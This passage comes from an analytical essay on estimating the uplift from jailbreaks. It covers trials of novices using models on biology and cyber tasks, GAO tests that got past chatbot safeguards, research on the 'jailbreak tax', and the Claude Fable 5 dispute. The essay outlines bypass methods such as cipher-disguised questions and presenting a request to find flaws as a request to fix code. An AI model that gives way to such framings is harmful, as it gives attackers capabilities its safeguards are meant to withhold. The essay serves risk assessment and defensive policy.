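On the first two sets, the novices with models also outscored experts who had no AI, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. Models alone generally outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 by itself, while novices using models scored 25. Many novices evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

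Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants a key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. If so, the models may have been most useful for finding the right information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret.

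The study was less rigorous than Active Site's in some ways. Only the 47 participants who did the coding and long-form tasks were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without models, and they supplied all the results for the written and multiple-choice questions. Ten people answering many questions reveal much less about novices in general than hundreds of people answering one each.

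Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, so it could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Participants were also answering test questions, some of which the models may have classified as harmless. The result is good evidence that refusals rarely stopped this kind of work, but it doesn't show how well the same safeguards would work against someone who openly asked for help making a weapon.

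The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts who used models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. The effect is large, but its practical importance depends on how often novices succeed without a model, since an odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 50% to 82%.

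UK AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. More determined people may have both used the model more and worked harder, which could explain the link. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell culture task and did not find it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It gives the usual explanation for the difference between these results and Active Site's, which is that practical skill is a significant barrier for non-experts even when AI gives them the information they need.

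Low power may also account for some of the difference. Suppose 20% of novices can write workable instructions and 10% of those can carry them out, so 2% succeed. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise the 20% to 54%, and overall success from 2% to 5.4%. The model would have nearly tripled the novices' chance of success, but a trial the size of Active Site's would produce only about four completions with the model and one or two without it, too few to distinguish the effect from chance.

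The time participants have may also affect the results. Someone with eight weeks can find online much of what a model would provide in a minute, but someone with a few hours often can't. The computer-based studies may therefore show mainly that models save time, which would help an impatient attacker more than a patient one.

### RAND's cyberattack trial

Cyberattacks happen entirely at a computer, so the large gains might appear there too. UK AISI commissioned RAND to test this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none.

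The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, though none were expert attackers. They worked on exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The exercises formed three chains, each simulating a complete attack.

Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate more for novices than for technical participants.

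| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge, compared with no AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues found that the effects on completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the increase in speed. Dividing the participants by skill made each comparison smaller. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, each comparison had roughly 40 people on each side. A trial of that size would miss a true rise from 30% to 48% more than half the time. Novices may have gained more than technical people, but the trial was too small to be sure.

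AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage. If this is right, a model could also increase the number of serious attempts.

Participants had more trouble with safeguards than in the biology study. Half of those who had AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more further messages to deal with it. Refusals probably slowed these people down, but the trial had no group using models without safeguards, so it can't show how much more they would have achieved without them.

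The result soon went out of date. Four weeks after the trial report, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person running it had no real knowledge of computer security, used simple prompts and occasionally dealt with a stalled process.

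This study did not randomly assign people to groups, so it was not a trial. But people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, so the researchers hardly needed a control group to see the difference. An agent does the work itself, so a novice's lack of skill matters much less than in the earlier trial, where the novice had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out.

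Sperisen and colleagues do not conclude that novices can now break into any system, because the targets in the exercises were unpatched and undefended, and AI can also help defenders. They argue that future tests should include people or systems that actively defend the targets. One model also saved some time by using progress that an earlier model had left on a target.

### Later trials

The trials since then have tried new designs. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported in July 2026 on a trial in which people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used three groups instead of two:

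- One group planned without a model on the first day, and revised its plans with one on the second.
- One planned without a model and then stopped.
- One planned with a model from the start and then stopped.

Gupta and colleagues compared the third group's work with the other two groups' first-day work to measure how much the model helped people write a new plan. They compared the first group's two versions to measure how much it helped people improve an existing plan. Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group it came from.

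The researchers confirmed a significant and meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. In the other fields, plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers did not confirm that the model made a material difference. They tested the model before its release, and the results influenced its safeguards.

Some of the first group's improvement may have come from having a second day rather than from the model, since most people can improve a plan given another day. A fourth group that revised its plans without a model would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

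A pilot by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggests one way to get more from small trials, though it did not study misuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

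METR's method gets useful information from every participant, including those who make only partial progress. In Active Site's main comparison, by contrast, 144 of the 153 participants counted as failures. Researchers could use METR's method for harmless laboratory tasks, but a model that halves the time an attacker needs doesn't necessarily double his chance of success.

### What a trial can reveal about one jailbreak

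All these trials tested whole models. A developer with a new jailbreak report has to rate one technique, often within days.

Active Site's trial is the most useful for estimating how much a jailbreak helps a user, because its participants used models without safety classifiers. Someone with a jailbreak that completely defeated the classifiers would have been in much the same position. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and reports that the forbidden answers these jailbreaks extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A trial of an unprotected model therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much a universal jailbreak would help the same kind of user. For a narrow jailbreak, the estimate is closer to an upper limit, because the user gets help with only part of the work.

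The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the jailbreak. UK AISI needed ten minutes of an expert's time to find and apply an already public technique to one model, and more than seven hours to develop a new technique for another model released six months later. A novice would presumably take far longer or give up, unless someone else published the technique.

To measure the uplift from a jailbreak, researchers would need three groups: one with the internet, one with the model and its normal safeguards, and one with the model and the jailbreak. The jailbreak's contribution is the difference in results between the last two groups. If the safeguards rarely stop anyone, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, this difference will be close to zero even when the model is very helpful. The jailbreak would then deserve a low rating only because the safeguards were already failing.

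Nobody is likely to run such a trial for each report. A single jailbreak will often contribute less than the whole model, and smaller effects need larger trials. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.9%, half the doubling discussed above, would take about 1,100 people in each group. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, wrote for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The companies released four new leading models while it was running.

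Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers already run on each model. A developer could extend this to jailbreaks by looking at where people in a trial got stuck. In Active Site's trial, for example, people got stuck choosing materials for the cloning task. A jailbreak that gets correct answers to questions about steps like this is probably worse than one that produces a long but general description of the same subject. A specialist could check in an afternoon which of these a jailbreak does.

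A trial of novices also provides little evidence about experts. Righetti points out that Active Site's trial covered only one kind of threat, and that a trial of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to design. Experts are harder to recruit, and researchers would have to define success at something nobody has done before. If a jailbreak mainly helps trained biologists, a small average effect on undergraduates doesn't show that it is harmless.

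Even for novices, the trial could mislead in either direction. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, which a real attacker would have to do. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than 156 hours and might learn to use the models better than the participants did.

The uplift from case D, the virology technique known to one research team, depends on when the model it unlocks was released. For a model from mid-2025, the best estimate is that the technique would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, but the true effect could range from slightly lowering the novice's chances to more than doubling them. The technique would probably help more with a late-2026 model, because newer models have stopped making some of the mistakes that held the participants back. Nobody has yet published a comparable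 trial showing how much more, so a developer should not use the 2025 result to justify a low rating for case D.

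## Uplift compared with what?

Uplift depends on where else the attacker could have looked. A developer can answer almost any jailbreak report by saying that the information is already public, but that doesn't necessarily make the uplift zero. Two people who agree that uplift is the right measure can still rate the same forbidden answer very differently if one compares the model with a library and the other with a rival chatbot.

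### Five baselines for one failure

Suppose a jailbreak gives novices a 40% chance of writing correct instructions for a restricted laboratory procedure in ten hours. The table compares this with what the same novices could do in that time with other kinds of help. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Difference made by the jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2% | 38 points | 20 |
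| Search engine | 5% | 35 points | 8 |
| Weaker commercial model | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| Downloadable model | 32% | 8 points | 1.25 |
| Willing human expert | 60% | −20 points | 0.67 |

A rater could call this failure severe or trivial without getting a single fact wrong.

The best baseline is whatever the attacker would have used instead. Attackers differ, so this is usually a mixture of alternatives. Suppose 70% of them would have used a search engine, 25% a downloadable model and 5% an expert they know. The model's uplift is 35 points for the first group and 8 for the second. It is zero for the third, whose members can ignore the model and ask the expert. The average uplift is therefore 0.70 × 35 + 0.25 × 8, or 26.5 points. A rater who assumed that everyone would use a downloadable model would estimate it at 8 points.

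*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes internet search as the typical baseline in uplift studies of weapons and cyber risks. It says that comparing a new model with other models instead has some value, but notes that a company can withdraw a closed model very quickly, while nobody can withdraw a downloadable one. A downloadable model is therefore a more stable baseline than a weaker commercial model, whose developer may soon block the attacker's request.

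The weaker commercial model probably has safeguards too. A fair comparison uses the answers an attacker can actually get from it, rather than those it could give without safeguards, and counts the effort of jailbreaking it. This matters for Anthropic's comparison with weaker models in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

A human expert is the right baseline for a state weapons programme, which can hire one, but a poor baseline for a lone attacker, because most experts would refuse to help him and some would report him to the police.

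### Public facts and usable instructions

"It's already public" is a strong reply when a single source contains the whole answer in a usable form, as in case B, the chatbot that repeats a library book, and in Kapoor and colleagues' Wikipedia example. The reply is much weaker when the facts are scattered. Someone who wants to use them must find the relevant ones, put them in the right order and notice which are wrong, and a novice may be unable to do any of this.

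Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and the internet has four plausible methods for each, only one of which works. Someone who chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of getting all ten right. Someone who knows enough to choose correctly 80% of the time has an 11% chance. If a model raises his accuracy on each step to 95%, he has a 60% chance, even though all the information it provided was already online.

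This assumes he can't tell when he has chosen badly. If mistakes are obvious and easy to correct, he can keep trying, and the model mostly saves him time.

Some evidence suggests that models do assemble answers this way. In *SearchAttack*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested jailbroken models that could search the web. Chinese-language searches returned little ready-made harmful material for most kinds of harm, and the models combined information from sources only indirectly related to the request. But models can leave the hardest choice to the user. In Active Site's trial, many novices asked for several options and then used one that didn't work.

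Some expert knowledge is hard to find even though it isn't secret. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) use the term "weak tacit knowledge" for expert judgement that someone could write down but that often remains unwritten or hard to find. A model that has read thousands of papers and forum posts may be able to supply some of it. A rater who asks only whether the facts are public would miss this help.

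Jia and colleagues also argue that a lack of basic laboratory skill offers little protection. They estimate that people can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the US in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems.

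These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. Most of Active Site's novices mastered pipetting, but many failed the cloning task even with a workable approach. Jia and colleagues are probably right about the simplest skills, but for harder procedures, correct instructions from a model may not be enough.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

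The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether chatbots would assemble public information into plans for an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, covers the four most-used chatbots in April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO randomly assigned two of them to plan an attack with explosives and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid.

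All four chatbots' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts, including a bomb squad commander.

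GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but it is concerned that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". This is the argument from assembly. The tests are good evidence for part of it, because they show that widely used chatbots with their safeguards on could produce plans that specialists took seriously.

The tests do not show how much the chatbots helped, because GAO reports no control group of people who planned the same attacks with only a search engine. "Weeks or months" is therefore an estimate, and an experienced investigator with a search engine might have needed as little as two days or as long as two months. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a novice might have taken much longer than 12 hours, or missed errors that an investigator would catch.

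The investigators tested each chatbot only once, so they couldn't measure how often it would produce a feasible plan. Four successes out of four are very unlikely to be a fluke. If each chatbot had only a 10% chance of success, all four would succeed one time in 10,000. But if the chance were 50%, all four would succeed about 6% of the time, so the true rate could be well below 100%.

GAO could have filled much of the gap fairly cheaply. A second team of investigators with similar experience could have spent 12 hours on the same scenarios with a search engine, and the same experts could have graded all the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot. Even a small comparison would have shown whether investigators without a chatbot usually produced slightly worse plans or no plans at all.

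If the chatbots save only time, they could still increase harm by leading more people to attempt attacks. Suppose 1,000 people seriously consider an attack, and 10 of them go ahead if planning takes 100 hours, but 50 do if it takes 10 hours. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Faster planning also gives the police less time to notice. But planning may not be what stops most people, in which case saving time on it would change very little.

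Reports of real misuse don't settle this either. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, but they might have attacked without it. It also reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with Anthropic's model and failed, though possibly for reasons other than the quality of its advice. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

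### How good are jailbroken answers?

An assembled answer is useful to an attacker only if it is mostly right, and some jailbreaks make a model much worse at answering. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse. Grading instructions for a weapon is difficult, so they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke them and checked whether the answers were correct. The loss of accuracy is the jailbreak tax:

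jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Some of the eight techniques tested barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of school mathematics problems right. Losing 91% of that accuracy, the largest loss on those problems in one experiment, would leave it with about 8%.

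How often a technique got past refusals did not reliably predict its tax. Two jailbreaks that worked about equally often could produce answers of very different quality. A developer who rates jailbreaks by how often the model complies could therefore give a high rating to one that produces mostly nonsense.

Yan and colleagues also found that a model that complies may still be wrong, but that a better jailbreaking technique can avoid many of the errors. They checked the claims in jailbroken answers against the web. When models could search repeatedly, about 62% of the checkable claims were correct with older techniques, compared with 94% with one the researchers had developed.

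The tax is also smaller for more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% and got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of the three models those classifiers protected.

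Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared three sizes of Llama. The results may differ because the two groups mostly tested different kinds of jailbreak. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the attacker disguises the question with a cipher, which more capable models are better at decoding. Nikolić and colleagues found the highest taxes when a second AI rewrote the question. If the rewrite loses an important detail, no model can recover it, however capable.

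The low tax for Opus 4.6 comes with several qualifications. The questions were harmless, all the models came from one company, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak. They used the correct answers to identify the best one. An attacker usually doesn't have those answers, so he might lose more accuracy than they report.

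The loss could also be larger on long tasks. In the ten-step example, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets all ten right 60% of the time. A 7.7% tax at each step would reduce that to 27%, and a 2% tax to 49%. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act by itself over many steps, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6.

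A rater can use the tax to check whether a jailbroken model still beats the baseline. Suppose a strong model normally answers 80% of the relevant questions correctly, and the attacker could otherwise use a model that answers freely and gets 60% right. The jailbreak helps the attacker only if its tax is below 25%, because a 25% tax would lower the strong model's accuracy to 60%. By this test, many jailbreaks of Opus 4.6 would be worth using. When given the most time to think, its average jailbroken accuracy was higher than the normal accuracy of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model, on every set of questions.

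Zhu and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make models less capable, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. The advice is more credible because the researchers work for Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbroken answers were usually poor. UK AISI's results for universal jailbreaks also support it.

### How small increases add up

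If each developer compares its new model with the models already available, risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of success without AI, and each of five successive releases multiplies that chance by 1.3. A regulator or company that allows any release that multiplies the chance by less than 1.5 would allow all five, and the chance of success would rise to about 7.4%.

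| Release | Chance of success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | 1.0 |
| First | 2.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 3.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.4% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 5.7% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 7.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Every release passes, but the total increase exceeds a factor of 1.5 by the second release and reaches 3.7 by the fifth. In 1,000 attempts, expected successes rise from 20 to 74. This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the baseline never goes back down.

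The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that many minor increases could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. It objects most strongly when a developer of downloadable models compares each release only with its own previous one, since the developer can't take a release back.

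Better defences could cancel this growth, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. To offset a 1.3-fold increase, defenders would have to reduce attackers' chance of success by about 23% after every release. They might manage this for scam emails by improving spam filters, but it would be much harder for a new pathogen.

The ratchet also works only if attackers can use the earlier models. If the third developer's safeguards work well, its model adds little to what attackers can do, and the fourth developer should leave it out of the baseline. A developer that points to a rival's model should therefore check what an attacker can get from it, not only what the model can do.

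The baseline at release can also become misleading later. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a downloadable model adds little risk if it only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But people can train it further after release and weaken its safety protections. The framework recommends that developers repeat their tests after any major change, such as giving a model new tools. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any of these baselines.

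### A baseline for each decision

The simplest remedy for the ratchet is a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline or Anthropic's 2023 one. In the example, it would show the full 3.7-fold increase. But testing against a fixed baseline gets harder each year, because researchers need a control group without modern AI, and people who have used chatbots for years may have learned things from them. If models keep improving, almost every serious jailbreak will also score far above an old baseline, so the scores won't help developers much in ranking them.

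An absolute limit would cap the total risk instead. If the limit were 50 expected successes a year and there were 1,000 attempts, the fourth release would break it by raising the total to 57. Applying the limit requires an estimate of the number of attempts, which is usually very uncertain. Developers could also dispute who is responsible for exceeding it. The fourth developer added 13 successes, but the first three together added 24, so it would seem unfair to restrict only the fourth.

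A cumulative account would multiply together the increases recorded for each release. This makes the ratchet visible, but the errors multiply too. If each release could increase uplift by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, the total increase after five releases could be a factor of 1.6 to 7.6. The uncertainty in a real account could easily be larger, since even Active Site's trial could not rule out a doubling. A cumulative account is probably most useful between occasional large trials against a fixed baseline, which would correct the errors before they grew too large.

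A moving baseline is still the right one for deciding whether to patch a particular jailbreak. Suppose the fifth model's developer can block a jailbreak completely, and attackers would then switch to the fourth model. Their chance of success would fall from 7.4% to 5.7%, so the patch would prevent about 17 successes in 1,000 attempts. Measured against a world without AI, the patch would appear to prevent 54, but attackers would still have the fourth model. A developer who used the larger number might accept many more false positives than the patch's real benefit justifies.

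This reasoning has a serious weakness when several models have the same problem. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and attackers can jailbreak all of them. If one company patches its model, attackers use another, so the patch prevents no harm. Each company can correctly conclude that its own patch is useless, although patching all five models would prevent a great deal of harm. The example is plausible, since UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Companies could avoid this outcome by agreeing to fix shared problems together, or by each rating the failure as if the others would fix it too.

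The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on arguments about rivals help only partly. OpenAI could relax its safeguards several times without any single change meaningfully raising the overall risk. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival constrains it more, but the rival may keep lowering its own standards. Anthropic requires extra approvals, which make the argument harder to use casually but don't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

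Downloadable models make coordination harder still, because no company can patch the copies that people already have. They also limit how long a patch to a closed model remains useful. Suppose a downloadable model will match the model in case D within six months and will answer the same virology questions. A developer who blocks the technique in the first week prevents that extra help for nearly six months, while one who takes five months prevents it for only one. If a downloadable model will catch up soon, the developer should fix the failure quickly or spend the time on something else.

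## Disputed jailbreak reports

In June 2026, a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government over one jailbreak report led to the company's newest public model going offline worldwide. Anthropic compared the answers in the report with what other models could produce and saw almost no uplift. Officials worried about what else the same technique might get out of the model. The two sides had no agreed grader, and for most jailbreak reports the only grader is still the company that made the model.

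### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safeguards had to stop the public from using the hacking skills that made Mythos dangerous.

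Researchers at Amazon tested Fable that week and found a way past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model, including other companies' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

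Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model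 already in wide public use.

Talks in Washington the following week ended without agreement. Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

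### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, to read Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on her company's website, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

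Anthropic's best argument is that other models could do the same. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight of the other models tested could write an equivalent demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

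Other public models are a fair baseline for measuring uplift here. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic says that other public models find the flaws in the report without any bypass. An attacker would therefore have had no reason to jailbreak Fable to find them, so the uplift for these flaws is close to zero.

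The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many attempts each model needed and whether the testers told it where to look. Some of the flaws were already public, so their descriptions may have been in the models' training data. That would make all the models, including Fable, look better at finding flaws than they are.

Anthropic and Moussouris also argue that the work was routine defence. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often tests the fix by trying the attack, so the scripts that Moussouris says test patches may be the same code that Anthropic says demonstrates an exploit. Even so, Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, not the exploit code that the company acknowledged on June 30.

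The company's third argument is that if a government consistently recalled models for narrow jailbreaks, it would stop almost all releases, because every model has them. CNAS reports that in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is worse than a narrow one by almost any standard, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that they disputed the claim that Fable offered a unique "uplift", arguing that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence of what other models can do, which the signatories knew from daily use, but it is not an independent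 assessment of Amazon's findings.

### The administration's case

The administration cared more about the model than about the particular flaws. Anthropic had kept the first version of Mythos from the public because it could find unknown flaws and link them into complete attacks by itself. Fable was a version of the same technology behind a filter, so a hole in its filter could matter much more than one in a weaker model's. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other models on the market a national security threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about GPT-5.5, although the open letter's signatories would dispute the size of the gap.

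The source was also credible. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if its warning hurt the company. It was among the first companies to use Mythos, so its researchers had a good idea of what the model could do. They got past Fable's safeguards within about two days of its release. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

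Better evidence for the administration's view came from UK AISI, which had developed its own jailbreak of Fable within hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several malicious steps using other software (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is much closer to an attack than fixing code is, but even this inconsistent result took specialists several days. Nobody has established that it influenced the order. Anthropic had disclosed the result in its documentation for the model.

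Officials also objected to how Anthropic reacted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks thought the refusal inconsistent, because Anthropic had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

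Ninety minutes is very little time to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people can use, and Anthropic needed about two weeks to review the evidence and build the new classifier. But it had heard from Amazon before the government contacted it. If it had offered to suspend Fable for a few days while both sides tested the technique, it might have avoided a much longer suspension.

### Interests and missing evidence

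Everyone involved had something at stake. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, so a finding that its safeguards had failed could have been very expensive. Amazon had conflicting interests. It was a major investor in Anthropic and, according to GeekWire, planned to invest up to $20 billion more, but it also sells cloud services to the government and develops competing models.

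The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials were reportedly upset that Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. If this is right, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

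Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic is not paying her. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years arguing that defensive security work should be exempt from export controls, so the company could probably predict her view of these controls. One official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

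Outsiders could not check Moussouris's description because Amazon had not published the report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The government's letter gave no specific reasons, and on June 12 Anthropic could only say which report it believed had prompted the order. The other companies that called officials have not published their evidence.

The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence behind this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company. Confirmed use by a hostile group would have justified a faster response, even to a modest flaw. Without the evidence, outsiders have no reason to give the suspicion much weight.

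### Demonstrated output and reach

Anthropic rated the bypass by the output that Amazon showed, while the administration rated it by what other people might get from the model with the same technique. The output shown sets a minimum for how bad a technique is, and the model's abilities set a maximum. The choice of measure hardly matters for a weak model, because the minimum and maximum are close together, but it mattered for Fable because they were very far apart.

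Suppose the output in Amazon's report has a harm of 1 and full access to Mythos's hacking skills has a harm of 1,000. If an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the technique leads to full access, the expected harm is about 11. At 10%, it is about 101, so the official's guess about that chance affects the estimate far more than the output Amazon demonstrated.

Rating jailbreak reports by output alone would give the lowest grades to the most careful researchers, because they often demonstrate a dangerous technique on something harmless. In software security, by contrast, CVSS raters score the reasonable worst case, even if the person who reported the flaw did much less with it.

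But if raters assume that every bypass reaches everything the model can do, every jailbreak of Fable gets the same grade. The grade then describes the model rather than the jailbreak, so a developer with 50 reports can't use it to decide which to fix first. This version of the standard would also keep any sufficiently capable model off the market, since nobody knows how to make one that can't be jailbroken.

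Raters can better judge what a technique could be used for by asking why it works. Amazon's technique worked because fixing code is a legitimate request. Somebody who wants to break into a bank's live systems can't easily present the whole attack as a repair, so the technique probably wouldn't help them much.

Fable may help attackers more with finding flaws. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could ask for a fix and learn where the flaw is. If Fable can repair flaws that weaker models don't notice, an attacker could get some of Mythos's most valuable skill by asking Fable to fix a popular open-source program. Neither the Amazon researchers' tests nor Anthropic's published comparison measured this, because both used the same set of known and planted flaws.

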